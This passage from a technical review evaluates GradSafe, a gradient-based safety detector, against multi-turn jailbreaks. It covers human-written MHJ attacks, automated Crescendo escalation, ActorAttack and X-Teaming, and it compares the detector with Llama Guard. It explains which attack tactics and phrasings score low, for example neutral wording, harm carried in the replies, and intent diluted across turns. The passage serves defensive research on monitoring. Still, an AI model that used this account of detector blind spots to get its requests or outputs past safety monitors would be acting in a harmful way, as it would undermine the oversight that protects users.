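| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

This accumulation happens only if the detector adds the gradients before computing the cosine. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that a weighted average of identical per-turn scores equals that score, however long the conversation. If ten messages each score 0.29, their average and maximum are both 0.29, but adding their gradients first gives a score of 0.69.

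If weak signals accumulate across turns, detectors should work better on wider windows than on single messages, and best on the full history. Longer attacks should also be easier to catch. Sheta and colleagues found that full-history scoring worked best on a Qwen model, but its accuracy was close to random.

Statisticians have studied a similar choice between looking for one strong signal and adding up many weak ones. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) considers p noisy measurements that may contain a signal. If only one measurement carries a signal, a test based on the largest measurement can detect a signal of about √(2 ln p), whereas a test based on the sum of squares needs one of about p^¼. With a million measurements, these values are 5.3 and 32. If at least about √p of the measurements carry a signal, the sum-of-squares test is close to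 optimal.

These results hold for large p, but conversations are short. For p = 10 the two expressions give 2.1 and 1.8, so they provide no reason to prefer the maximum in a ten-turn conversation. The comparison is also only approximate, because joining messages adds vectors rather than squared scores. The best window depends on how attackers distribute their intent, which has to be measured.

### Case 3: the unsafe content is in the replies

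If the attacker asks only mild questions and the model supplies the harmful material, a detector that reads only user messages has no unsafe signal to accumulate. Setting a = 0 in the formula for weak signals gives a score of 0 for every m, so no choice of window helps.

Corll's own detector has the same limit, though it uses a different kind of signal. It looks for suspicious phrases in each turn and raises the conversation's score when they recur. It caught 91% of attacks that Corll had assembled from such phrases, but none in a set of attacks that escalate gradually in innocuous language.

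In this case, ROC-AUC should be near 0.5 at every window size if the attacker's messages resemble ordinary ones. It could fall below 0.5 if the attacker writes more neutrally than ordinary users do. Scoring the same conversations with and without the assistant's replies would be a decisive test. Including the replies adds terms for their tokens to the gradient sum, so detection should improve if this explanation is right. If an attack remains undetectable even with the replies included, it must go undetected for some other reason.

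### Where real gradients depart from the model

The benign vectors are probably not at right angles to the reference. If they point away from it, as GradSafe's safe reference prompts do on the slices it keeps, they cancel part of the signal as well as diluting it. If each benign message has a similarity of −0.2 to the reference, two of them reduce the score of the unsafe message in Case 1 from 1 to 0.40, rather than to the 0.58 predicted for right angles, and five reduce it to 0.

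Gradients from benign messages can also point partly in the unsafe direction. Sheta and colleagues tested for this overlap by estimating directions typical of benign conversations and removing them from the gradients. In a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 benign conversations, this lowered ROC-AUC from 0.78 to 0.70. If the benign directions were at right angles to the unsafe signal, removing them should have reduced noise and improved detection. The sample is small, but the result suggests that benign and unsafe gradients share directions.

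Messages also contribute unequally, because the model's attention mechanism gives some tokens much more influence on the reply than others. Katz and colleagues measured this in GPT2-xl, an older model, using short factual prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays for". Most tokens contributed almost nothing. The largest contributions came from the subject's tokens in the early layers and from the last token around the second quarter of the layers.

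If each benign vector has length r instead of 1, the score in Case 1 becomes 1/√(1 + k·r²). Six benign messages with r = 0.3 reduce it only to 0.81, while two with r = 2, perhaps because the user pasted in long documents, reduce it to 0.33. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of dilution on its own. Because GradSafe scores each slice separately, a message may also hide the signal in some slices but not others.

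Treating each message's vector as fixed leaves out messages that are harmful only in combination. Someone might define a code in one message and use it in the next, without either message carrying even a weak signal on its own. Context would then help because the model processes the two messages together.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a detector on attacks that spread a word-substitution cipher over several user messages. The detector uses no gradients. It converts text into a vector and checks whether that vector is closer to stored harmful examples or to benign ones. They counted a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered the detector. When the detector read only the current message, it missed 6.3% of attacks and flagged 51% of benign conversations. When it read all user messages so far, it missed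 4.2% and flagged 22%.

Adding context reduced both kinds of error, as it would if weak signals accumulated. But part of the gain may come from the threshold, which Qiu and Li had set on complete prompts. A complete prompt is more like an accumulated history than a fragment. The improvement with longer windows therefore doesn't prove that every message carries a little of the signal.

The formulas also do not predict ROC-AUC, which depends on benign scores as well. In the idealised version of Case 1, a wholly benign conversation scores 0, so an attack diluted to 0.38, or even 0.10, still ranks above it. ROC-AUC therefore stays at 1, even though the fixed cut-off of 0.25 misses the attack at 0.10. Dilution lowers ROC-AUC only if some benign conversations score at least as high as some of the diluted attacks.

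Benign scores can also rise with context. If each benign message leans towards the reference by a = 0.1, the accumulation formula predicts that the conversation's score will rise from 0.10 at one turn to 0.30 at ten. With a = 0.3, an attack's score rises from 0.29 to 0.69. The wider gap should make it easier to rank attacks above benign conversations, but GradSafe's original threshold would now flag the benign conversation too.

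*SafeDream* (2026) addresses this kind of drift in a detector that scores the risk of each turn. It converts each score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and adds the difference to a running total that cannot fall below zero. Ordinary turns leave the total near zero, while a series of slightly suspicious ones raises it. The subtraction works only if the benign average comes from traffic like the service's own.

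### How max pooling multiplies false alarms

Scoring each message separately avoids dilution, but it gives a benign conversation more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose the detector wrongly flags each benign turn with probability p, independently of the others. A conversation of m turns escapes with probability (1 − p)^m, so max pooling flags it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

To hold this at 5%, the developer needs a per-turn rate of p = 1 − 0.95^(1/m).

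| Turns | Benign conversations flagged if p = 2% | Per-turn rate needed for 5% per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.00% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 1.70% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.10% |

The chance of a false alarm during a conversation depends heavily on which benign prompts are used to estimate p. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which concerns safety filters for encrypted prompts, reports that GradSafe flagged 3 of 1,805 benign prompts, or 0.17%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent turns is 1.6%. It rises to 16% with GradSafe's 1.7% false positive rate on ToxicChat, and to 75% with its 12.8% rate on the deliberately alarming prompts of XSTest. These ten-turn figures are projections from single prompts, not measurements on conversations.

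Turns within a conversation are rarely independent. Someone who asks one question about poisons for a detective novel will probably ask more. If all the scores in a conversation were perfectly correlated, ten turns would be no more likely than one to produce a false alarm.

Geneticists face the same problem when they test many related gene variants. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* describes replacing the number of tests with a smaller "effective number" of independent ones. If ten turns behave like four independent ones, a per-turn false-alarm rate of 2% gives 7.8% per conversation instead of 18.3%. Correlation does not remove the inflation unless it is nearly perfect. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for P-values and confidence intervals*, a study of methods for medical trials, reports a simulation with each test set at 5% and a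 correlation of 0.8 between tests. The chance of at least one false alarm was still about 8%.

Correlation also concentrates false alarms on particular users. Suppose 90% of benign conversations have a per-turn false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and the other 10%, on sensitive subjects, have a rate of 15.5%. The average is still 2%. Over ten turns, the detector flags 12.5% of all benign conversations, fewer than the 18.3% expected if false alarms were independent across turns. But it flags 81% of the conversations on sensitive subjects and 5% of the rest.

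*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both dilution and inflated false alarms in activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on very long ones, mostly computer code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Two probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of long benign prompts. A third, which took the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts. Taking a maximum can therefore work if the individual scores are steady enough.

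A developer can avoid estimating the correlation by calibrating on whole conversations. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a safe conversation as a false alarm if any step triggers the monitor, and choose a single threshold that keeps the share of such conversations below a target. One of their two procedures corrects slightly for sample size. With 99 safe conversations and a 5% target, the threshold may flag at most four. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, and only if future conversations come from the same distribution, including the same mix of lengths.

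## Tests on multi-turn attacks written by people

In September 2026, Sheta, Deuja, Masoudi and Fang published a direct test of GradSafe on conversations. Minghong Fang also co-wrote GradSafe, so the team knew the method well and had some interest in its success. That interest is less of a concern because most of the results were unfavourable to GradSafe.

### Design of the test

Sheta and colleagues built a new reference direction for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The attacks were all 537 conversations in MHJ. For benign conversations, they sampled 2,000 WildChat conversations with at least two user messages, matching the lengths of the attacks. The sample has 740 conversations with two or three user messages, 680 of medium length and 580 long ones. MHJ attacks average 5.4 user messages, more than twice the WildChat average. Without matching, a detector that takes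 the highest of several scores could do well simply because attacks have more scores.

The detector read only the user messages. Sheta and colleagues kept GradSafe's scoring rule unchanged so that any difference between settings would come from how they assembled the text. Their formula shows a single cosine similarity over all the safety-critical parameters, whereas Xie and colleagues average the similarities of separate slices. The formula may be shorthand, and either way it is the same for every window size.

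MHJ is probably harder for GradSafe than a collection that also included failed attacks. Li and colleagues had testers attack versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. They kept only the conversations that both a human reviewer and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified as successful attacks. Every conversation in MHJ had therefore already got past the safety training of a model closely related to Llama 3.1, and GradSafe depends on that kind of training.

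### The Context Window Scanner

GradSafe scores one text, so Sheta and colleagues needed a rule for turning a conversation into texts. Their Context Window Scanner moves through the user messages h₁, h₂, ..., hₘ. At each message t, it joins that message to the W − 1 messages before it, with a horizontal line between messages, and scores the result. The conversation gets the highest score from any window:

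S_W = max over t = 1, ..., m of S(h₍ₜ₋W₊₁₎ + ... + hₜ)

Here S is the GradSafe score, and the plus signs mean joining text. When there are fewer than W messages so far, the window begins at h₁.

Suppose a user asks how banks contact their customers, then what makes an email persuasive, then asks for an email that will get people to hand over their bank passwords, and finally asks for a shorter version. The scores in the table are invented.

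| Setting | Messages in each scored text | Scores | Conversation's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 1; 2; 3; 4 | 0.02; 0.06; 0.40; 0.05 | 0.40 |
| W = 2 | 1; 1–2; 2–3; 3–4 | 0.02; 0.05; 0.30; 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Full history | 1–4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The third message reveals the attack, and each message joined to it lowers the score. If every message carried a weak signal, joining them would raise the score, so comparing window sizes can show how the signal is distributed across messages.

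Sheta and colleagues describe full-history scoring as the limit of a very wide window, but with a window of four, their formula also scores message 1, messages 1–2 and messages 1–3 of this conversation, then takes the maximum. A wide window can therefore give a higher score than the full history but never a lower one.

The scanner needs one backward pass per user message, whatever the window size, and can run during the conversation. But Sheta and colleagues evaluated it on finished conversations, so a flag at any point counts as a detection. In the example, a detector that flagged only the request for a shorter version would be counted as detecting the attack, even though the model might already have written the email.

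### Results by window size

The detector worked best when it scored one message at a time.

| Text scored | ROC-AUC | 95% interval | Average precision | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 0.810 | 0.790–0.831 | 0.514 | 50.8% |
| 2 messages | 0.787 | 0.765–0.809 | 0.465 | 42.3% |
| 3 messages | 0.761 | 0.738–0.784 | 0.428 | 40.0% |
| 4 messages | 0.757 | 0.733–0.780 | 0.415 | – |
| 5 messages | 0.750 | 0.726–0.773 | 0.406 | – |
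| 7 messages | 0.736 | 0.712–0.759 | 0.385 | – |
| Full history | 0.738 | 0.713–0.761 | 0.404 | 32.0% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data. Neighbouring intervals overlap, but the detector scored the same conversations in every setting, so the differences between settings are more precise than the intervals suggest. One-message windows beat three-message windows by 0.049 (interval 0.033 to 0.064). The difference between three-message and four-message windows was only 0.005, and its interval includes zero.

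So most of the loss came from the first two added messages. The later flattening results partly from the method, because a conversation with three user messages produces the same windows at W = 3, 4, 5 and 7, and 37% of the benign sample had two or three messages.

At a false positive rate of 10% (200 of the 2,000 benign conversations flagged), one-message windows worked best, but they still missed almost half of the attacks, catching 273 of 537. Full-history scoring caught 172 at the same rate.

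GradSafe's best average precision here was 0.514, well below the 0.755 it reached on a closely related measure on the single prompts in ToxicChat, even though attacks were much rarer there. The gap can't be attributed to multiple turns alone, because Xie and colleagues used Llama 2, and GradSafe later did worse on Llama 3 than on Llama 2 even with single prompts. The choice of benign data also affects the results. With clean synthetic conversations as the benign data, the three-message setting reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the same attacks.

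Sheta and colleagues also kept the jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests they found among the WildChat conversations in the benign set, so removing them would probably raise the ROC-AUC somewhat.

The intervals account only for the choice of conversations, not the choice of reference prompts, which noticeably changed GradSafe's results in tests by Xie and colleagues. Sheta and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results comes from one reference direction and one benign benchmark.

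### Long conversations

Full-history scoring fell further behind one-message windows on long conversations, as expected if added messages dilute the signal. On conversations with seven or more user messages, ROC-AUC was 0.862 with one-message windows, 0.863 with two, 0.837 with three and 0.741 with the full history. The gap between one-message windows and the full history was 0.12, compared with 0.07 over conversations of all lengths.

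Dilution alone does not easily explain why adding one neighbouring message to each window did not hurt performance on long conversations. In the simplified model, an unrelated neighbour of equal weight would cut the score of an unsafe message by about 30%. The neighbouring messages in long attacks may carry some of the signal, or they may contribute too little to the gradient to lower the score much.

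One-message windows also did better on long conversations than overall. If a long attack had only one revealing message, length should have made detection harder, because a long benign conversation has more chances to produce a high score by accident. The improvement suggests that long attacks often contain several suspicious messages. That would fit the account of one tester, who recalled in a survey by Li and colleagues that the model kept refusing a harmful request, so they had to explain repeatedly that it was part of a game.

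Sheta and colleagues do not say whether they ranked long attacks only against long benign conversations. If they used all 2,000 benign conversations, the long attacks had an advantage under max pooling because they had more windows, and so more chances to score high. That advantage would explain part of the improvement and part of the wider gap.

### Results by attack tactic

Li and colleagues' testers labelled each attack with its main tactic, although many combined several. "Hidden Intention Streamline" is a series of turns that each seem harmless but together amount to a harmful request. "Injection" supplies text or instructions designed to force a particular output. "Obfuscation" hides the request with symbols, substitute words or foreign languages, and "Request Framing" places it in a fictional, urgent or emotional setting. The table leaves out "Echoing", which has only three attacks.

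| Tactic | Attacks | ROC-AUC, W = 1 | W = 3 | W = 7 | Loss from W = 1 to W = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Request | 146 | 0.762 | 0.728 | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Hidden Intention Streamline | 109 | 0.801 | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| Injection | 32 | 0.904 | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.04 |
| Obfuscation | 156 | 0.791 | 0.724 | 0.695 | 0.10 |
| Output Format | 23 | 0.890 | 0.864 | 0.827 | 0.06 |
| Request Framing | 68 | 0.898 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.10 |

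One-message windows performed best for every tactic. The three smallest groups had the highest values, so the order of those three means little.

Direct requests had the lowest ROC-AUC, although they should be the easiest attacks for a detector of plainly unsafe messages. Selection may explain part of this result. MHJ leaves out blatant requests that the model refused, unless the tester found another way to succeed, so its direct requests are the ones that got past the model's safety training. Whatever got them past it may also have caused GradSafe to miss them.

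Attack length may also have contributed. Li and colleagues' printed example of a direct request is a single message asking for a sample phishing email. Sheta and colleagues compared each tactic with the whole benign sample, in which every conversation has at least two user messages, so very short attacks had fewer chances to score high. Wider windows also add little context to short attacks, which would explain why they barely affected this group. Sheta and colleagues do not report attack length by tactic, so this explanation remains untested.

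The Hidden Intention attacks come closest to spreading their intent over several turns. If every message in them looked harmless, a detector that reads one message at a time should score about 0.5 on them. The detector scored 0.80, about the same as on MHJ as a whole.

An example from Li and colleagues suggests why. The user mentions an aunt who fell for a romance scam, asks what such scams are and how scammers operate, then requests an example script with talking points and replies to typical objections. A worried relative might send the opening messages, but the request for a script is suspicious by itself, and the user then asks how "the scammer" should handle objections. The harmless opening makes the model more likely to comply, but a detector can find evidence of the harmful purpose in the later messages alone.

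Widening the window to seven messages reduced ROC-AUC for this tactic by 0.10, slightly more than for any other. If each message had contributed a weak unsafe signal, joining the messages should have improved detection of this tactic the most.

### Three remedies that failed

Sheta and colleagues tried three ways to improve the detector on real benign conversations. They compared each with three-message windows, which had already performed worse than one-message windows.

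One remedy was to subtract a baseline computed from the context, or divide by it, to isolate what the newest message adds. On the full set, this lowered ROC-AUC from 0.761 to 0.667 for a simple difference, 0.675 for a ratio and 0.717 for a difference that used projections. Sheta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction removed useful signal along with the benign context.

Subtracting the score of the earlier messages can rank a benign conversation above an attack. Suppose the earlier messages of an attack score 0.30 and the window with the newest message scores 0.35. Both texts look unsafe, but the difference is only 0.05. A benign conversation that goes from 0.02 to 0.12 would rank higher, with a difference of 0.10. Subtraction works only if the context is harmless, so its failure suggests that the messages around the most revealing one often carry some signal too.

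Another remedy, which removed directions typical of benign conversations, also reduced accuracy in the small pilot described earlier. It too appears to have removed part of the signal it was meant to reveal.

The last remedy Sheta and colleagues tried was to build the unsafe reference direction from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts. This is the most direct test of whether calibration on single prompts causes the problem, but it used only 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations. ROC-AUC was 0.781 with the original reference and 0.751 with the new one, a difference of 12 out of 400 pairs of an attack and a benign conversation. By a standard formula, a ROC-AUC of 0.78 from a sample this small has a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.93. The pilot gives no sign that a multi-turn reference helps, but it is far too small to rule out a useful improvement.

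Sheta and colleagues conclude that no simple adjustment fixes the detector. Their evidence supports this well for subtracting context, but it is too early to say whether the conclusion holds for the multi-turn reference.

### Dilution or one revealing message

Sheta and colleagues explain the advantage of short windows by dilution, which requires the signal to be concentrated in a few messages.

The same results would therefore follow if most MHJ attacks contained at least one message that revealed the attack's purpose. In that case, the results would show that a detector can find such a message inside a conversation and that the surrounding text makes this harder. They would provide little evidence about attacks in which no single message reveals the purpose.

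The tactic results favour this interpretation. Only 109 of the 537 attacks (20%) are labelled as using turns that seem harmless in isolation, and the detector caught even those at about the average rate when it read single messages. The gap between short windows and the full history is also wider on long conversations, which fits a concentrated signal.

However, the signal is probably spread over more than one message. Subtraction failed, and two-message windows worked well on long conversations. Both results suggest that several messages in an attack look unsafe to some degree. An attacker who rephrases a refused request three times would produce this pattern. This is different from an attack whose intent is visible only when the messages are read together.

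Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) offer some weaker evidence from a test of other detectors in *Conf-Guard*. They also compared MHJ attacks with benign WildChat conversations. They had a language model write the missing replies and set each detector's threshold to stop 5% of benign conversations. They counted an attack as caught only if the detector stopped it by the first malicious prompt, a stricter rule than flagging it at any point.

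In the setting where detectors act before the model replies, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 18 of 86 attacks without the conversation's history and 20 with it. In a second version of the test, it caught 18 of 89 without the history and 21 with it. If the harmful intent in MHJ's attacks were mostly spread over turns, the history should have helped more. But Llama Guard may use the history poorly, since adding it reduced the number of attacks caught from 76 to 29 on a set of 208 written by a language model.

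The same test suggests that MHJ conversations contain evidence that small detectors miss. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the conversation so far, caught 63 of the 86 attacks by the first malicious prompt and stopped 14% of benign conversations. In the second version, it caught only 47 of 89 at a similar false alarm rate, so the estimate is rough. GPT-4.1's input also included the earlier replies, while GradSafe's did not. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem did not test gradient-based detectors.

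Part of GradSafe's drop in accuracy with wider windows may come from how Sheta and colleagues joined the messages. A model normally sees each user message in its own turn, with its own replies in between. The scanner gives it only the user messages, as one block of text divided by lines. A message such as "expand on the second point" makes no sense in that block, because the list it refers to was in a reply. The reference direction comes from ordinary single prompts, so these blocks may also be unlike anything GradSafe was calibrated on. The experiment therefore shows that joining user messages this way reduces accuracy on Llama 3.1, but it doesn't show that context itself is unhelpful.

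Other studies also provide evidence against a general rule that more context hurts. Qiu and Li tested a gradient-free detector on cipher attacks and found that it made fewer errors when it read the user's history. Dilution also doesn't explain why full-history scoring did best on Qwen in tests by Sheta and colleagues.

MHJ does not record which message first reveals an attack's purpose, so its labels cannot separate the two kinds of attack. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a training set that separates them. In one group, a single adversarial message appears late in an otherwise benign conversation. In another, each message may look benign and only the conversation's overall direction reveals the harm. If one-message windows worked on the first group but did no better than chance on the second, that would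 strongly support the view that GradSafe's success on MHJ depends on revealing messages.

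## Tests on automated attacks and on a second model

Human testers often wrote at least one message that revealed their purpose. Crescendo, the automated attack that escalates gradually, is designed to avoid such messages. Sheta and colleagues found that GradSafe did no better than chance on Crescendo conversations with one-message windows and worse than chance with wider ones.

### The Crescendo test

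The team took 200 harmful objectives from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A model with 70 billion parameters pursued each objective in conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, whose gradients GradSafe then used. Each attack could last up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times, withdrawing a message that the target refused and trying another. An automatic scorer rated the replies, and a rating of 0.9 or more counted as a successful attack.

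The attack succeeded on 149 objectives. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacking model's prompt exceeded the 8,192-token limit, and every run that finished succeeded. Long conversations make long prompts, so the crashed runs were probably the ones in which the target resisted most. The successful conversations were short, with 3.1 user messages on average and seven at most.

No transcripts survived from the crashed runs. In a second version of the dataset, Sheta and colleagues replaced each missing transcript with the original HarmBench objective as a single user message. GradSafe was built for blunt, single-message requests like these, and including the 51 messages raised ROC-AUC with one-message windows from 0.50 to 0.59. The team left them out of its main results for this reason.

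The ROC-AUC for all 200 attacks is an average over the attacks, so the value for the 51 plain requests follows from the values for all 200 and for the other 149: (200 × 0.586 − 149 × 0.502) / 51 = 0.83. The table gives the reported values, with the derived ones in the last column. All use the same 2,000 WildChat conversations as benign data.

| Text scored | MHJ (537) | Successful Crescendo (149) | Crescendo with the 51 added (200) | The 51 plain requests alone |
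|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 2 messages | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 3 messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 7 messages | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Full history | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

The 95% interval for successful Crescendo attacks is 0.45 to 0.55 with one-message windows and 0.26 to 0.35 with three-message windows. The three-message interval is entirely below 0.5, so sampling error does not explain the low ranking.

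A plain request is a single message, so its score is the same in every row, and the rise from 0.83 to 0.93 must come from the benign conversations, which scored lower when their messages were joined. Crescendo attacks nevertheless ranked lower relative to the benign conversations after joining, which suggests that the attacks' scores fell even more. This is only an indication, because plain requests score higher than most Crescendo attacks, so the two comparisons depend on different parts of the benign score range.

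### Why the attacks score low

Sheta and colleagues examined the successful conversations and offered four reasons for the low scores. The messages are neutral and formal, without the commands or jailbreak phrases typical of single-prompt attacks. The unsafe content usually appears in the model's replies, which the detector does not process. The harmless opening questions dilute any weak signal from the later ones. Real users' conversations can be emotional, look adversarial or cover sensitive subjects, and may produce a stronger unsafe gradient than Crescendo's polished questions.

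Dilution cannot explain the 0.50 for one-message windows, because no messages are joined there. The missing replies explain why the detector finds little, but alone they would give a ROC-AUC near 0.5, not 0.31. For attacks to rank below benign conversations, either their messages must point away from the reference direction or the benign ones must lean towards it. The neutral wording could make the attacks point away, and the sensitive content in WildChat could make the benign messages lean towards it. The team did not test the four reasons separately, for example by adding the replies or removing sensitive conversations from the benign set.

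Because GradSafe relies on the model's safety training, the choice of target model probably contributed too. Crescendo searches for messages that the target will answer, and here the target and the detector were the same model. Sheta and colleagues are right that the attack was not optimised against the gradient score, but it did select for messages that failed to trigger that model's safety training, which is nearly the same thing. MHJ's attacks got past a related model rather than the detector itself, so this selection was probably weaker there. Scoring the Crescendo conversations with another model's gradients would show how much this matters.

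Backtracking may also have removed useful evidence. The study does not specify whether the scored conversations include the messages that Crescendo withdrew after a refusal. If they don't, the detector never received the messages the target had refused as harmful, although a real service would have received them.

### The effect of conversation length

The benign conversations were matched in length to MHJ, not to Crescendo. Of the 2,000, 29% have seven or more user messages, while the typical successful Crescendo attack has three. Max pooling gives longer conversations more chances to produce a high score.

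A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that every message, in attacks and benign conversations alike, gets a random score from the same distribution. When an attack with a messages is compared with a benign conversation of b messages, the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the attack wins with probability

a / (a + b)

If a detector could not tell the messages apart, an attack with three messages would score higher than a benign conversation of three messages half the time, but higher than one of ten messages only 23% of the time. Its ROC-AUC would be about 0.40 if the short, medium and long benign conversations average 2.5, 5 and 10 messages. Scores within a conversation are correlated, which would bring this closer to 0.5.

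One-message windows may therefore contain a weak signal despite the 0.50. Single Crescendo messages might rank somewhat above ordinary ones when compared with benign conversations of the same length. Sheta and colleagues do not make this comparison, although they already have the scores needed for it.

However, length cannot explain everything, because full-history scoring has a ROC-AUC of only 0.32 even though it gives each conversation one score and takes no maximum. A long benign conversation could still score higher than a short one if weak signals added up across its messages. There is no sign of this in the results for plain requests, since fewer benign conversations outscored them under full-history scoring than under any other setting.

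### Why reversing the score does not help

Sheta and colleagues warn against trying to turn a ROC-AUC of 0.31 into 0.69 by flagging low scores instead of high ones. With three-message windows, the reversed detector would get about 0.70 on Crescendo but 0.24 on MHJ and 0.14 on the plain requests, so it would let through people who openly ask for something harmful. A service cannot choose the direction to suit the attack because it does not know in advance which kind it will receive.

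Flagging both very high and very low scores would avoid that contradiction, but each end would add false positives. It would also work only if successful Crescendo attacks were concentrated among the lowest scores, and a ROC-AUC of 0.31 does not establish that. The attacks could score just below the middle of the benign range, where any cut-off that caught them would also flag a large share of ordinary users. If their low ranking under max pooling comes partly from length, the reversed detector would partly be detecting short conversations.

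### Other automated attacks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared safety filters on Llama 3 8B and found that GradSafe also performed poorly on two other automated multi-turn attacks. ActorAttack uses the model's knowledge to find indirect routes to a harmful topic. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan, refine and check an attack. GradSafe let through 86% of the ActorAttack prompts and 99% of the X-Teaming prompts. For six kinds of single-prompt attack, the share it let through ranged from 4% to 77%. For a seventh kind, harmful requests written in Bengali, the share was 92%.

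These results use a fixed threshold, so they do not show whether the attacks ranked below benign prompts, as Crescendo did. Many of the prompts that got past GradSafe also drew no harmful answer. ActorAttack obtained a harmful answer from Llama 3 in 23% of attempts without a filter and 19% with GradSafe. X-Teaming succeeded in 91% of attempts without a filter and 95% with GradSafe. This increase does not show that GradSafe made matters worse, because X-Teaming adapts to its target and so produced different prompts each time. Still, another team using different attacks found that GradSafe gave almost no protection against the team's strongest multi-turn attack.

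### Llama Guard 3 with user messages only

Sheta and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's trained safety classifier, on the same conversations and again gave it only the user messages. It did worse than GradSafe on both kinds of attack. The last column is derived as before.

| Text scored | MHJ | Successful Crescendo | The 51 plain requests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message | – | 0.14 | 0.50 |
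| 3 messages | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Full history | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

On MHJ, the detector's best F1 was 0.349, the same score it would get by flagging every conversation. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught none of the successful Crescendo attacks.

The protocol puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* labels the user's and the assistant's turns and has the model judge only the last message. Developers can use Llama Guard to judge either a user message before the assistant replies or the reply itself. The test covered only user messages, removed the assistant's earlier replies and, in the wider windows, merged several turns into one message.

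A detector can catch many more attacks when it also sees the model's replies. In the test by Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, the small version of Llama Guard 3 caught 18 of 86 MHJ attacks from user messages alone, and 51 when it judged each reply together with the message that prompted it. On 208 attacks written by a language model, the number rose from 70 to 162. The two counts use slightly different definitions. With user messages alone, the detector had to flag an attack by the first malicious prompt, but with replies it only had to stop the attack before a harmful reply reached the user.

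Checking replies does not guarantee that a detector will stop attacks, though. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an older version of Llama Guard that checked replies reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 22.7% to 22.3%. GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons step by step before giving its verdict, also checked replies and reduced the rate to 10.7%.

Missing replies also cannot explain the 0.50 on the plain requests. A blunt HarmBench objective needs no context, and Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise such requests. Yet about half of the WildChat conversations contained a message that scored higher. Some WildChat conversations do include harmful material, which Llama Guard may have been right to flag, but probably not half of them.

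The result on MHJ is odd too. In the test by Sheta and colleagues, the full-size Llama Guard 3 caught 8% of the attacks at an FPR of 10%, fewer than random flagging would catch. The much smaller version caught 21% at an FPR of 5% in the test by Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem. Zhang and colleagues used a cleaner benign sample, which explains some of the gap. The way Sheta and colleagues turned Llama Guard's output into a score may explain more of it, so their comparison is weak evidence that gradients detect multi-turn attacks better than a trained classifier does.

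### Qwen2.5 and the missing baseline

To check whether the MHJ results depended on Llama, Sheta and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used the same unsafe prompts to select Qwen's safety-critical parameters and build a new reference direction, then scored the same attacks and benign conversations.

| Text scored | ROC-AUC | 95% interval | Average precision | TPR at 10% FPR |
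|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 0.561 | 0.535–0.589 | 0.246 | 14.5% |
| 2 messages | 0.564 | 0.537–0.589 | 0.251 | 14.3% |
| 3 messages | 0.573 | 0.547–0.598 | 0.248 | 12.9% |
| 4 messages | 0.565 | 0.539–0.592 | 0.244 | 12.5% |
| 5 messages | 0.563 | 0.537–0.588 | 0.239 | 12.1% |
| 7 messages | 0.555 | 0.528–0.581 | 0.234 | 10.1% |
| Full history | 0.591 | 0.567–0.616 | 0.246 | 9.7% |

Every setting is slightly better than random by ROC-AUC, and none is useful. On Llama 3.1, the worst setting reached 0.736.

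Sheta and colleagues emphasise that the order of the settings by ROC-AUC reversed, with full-history scoring now the best. But at an FPR of 10%, full-history scoring caught the smallest share of attacks, slightly below the 10% that random flagging would catch, and one-message windows caught the largest. Two-message windows had the highest average precision. Because there was so little signal to dilute, the order of the settings is poor evidence for or against dilution. The test does show that a developer cannot assume that the Llama results will hold on another model.

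It is harder to tell why the detector failed on Qwen. The new reference direction may have been too poor to work even on single prompts, or it may have worked on single prompts and failed on conversations. Only the second would be a failure to generalise from one turn to many. The study does not report a single-prompt score for either model's reference direction. For Llama, the score of 0.83 on the 51 plain requests partly makes up for this, since it shows that the reference could pick out blunt requests from real conversations, but there is no comparable result for Qwen.

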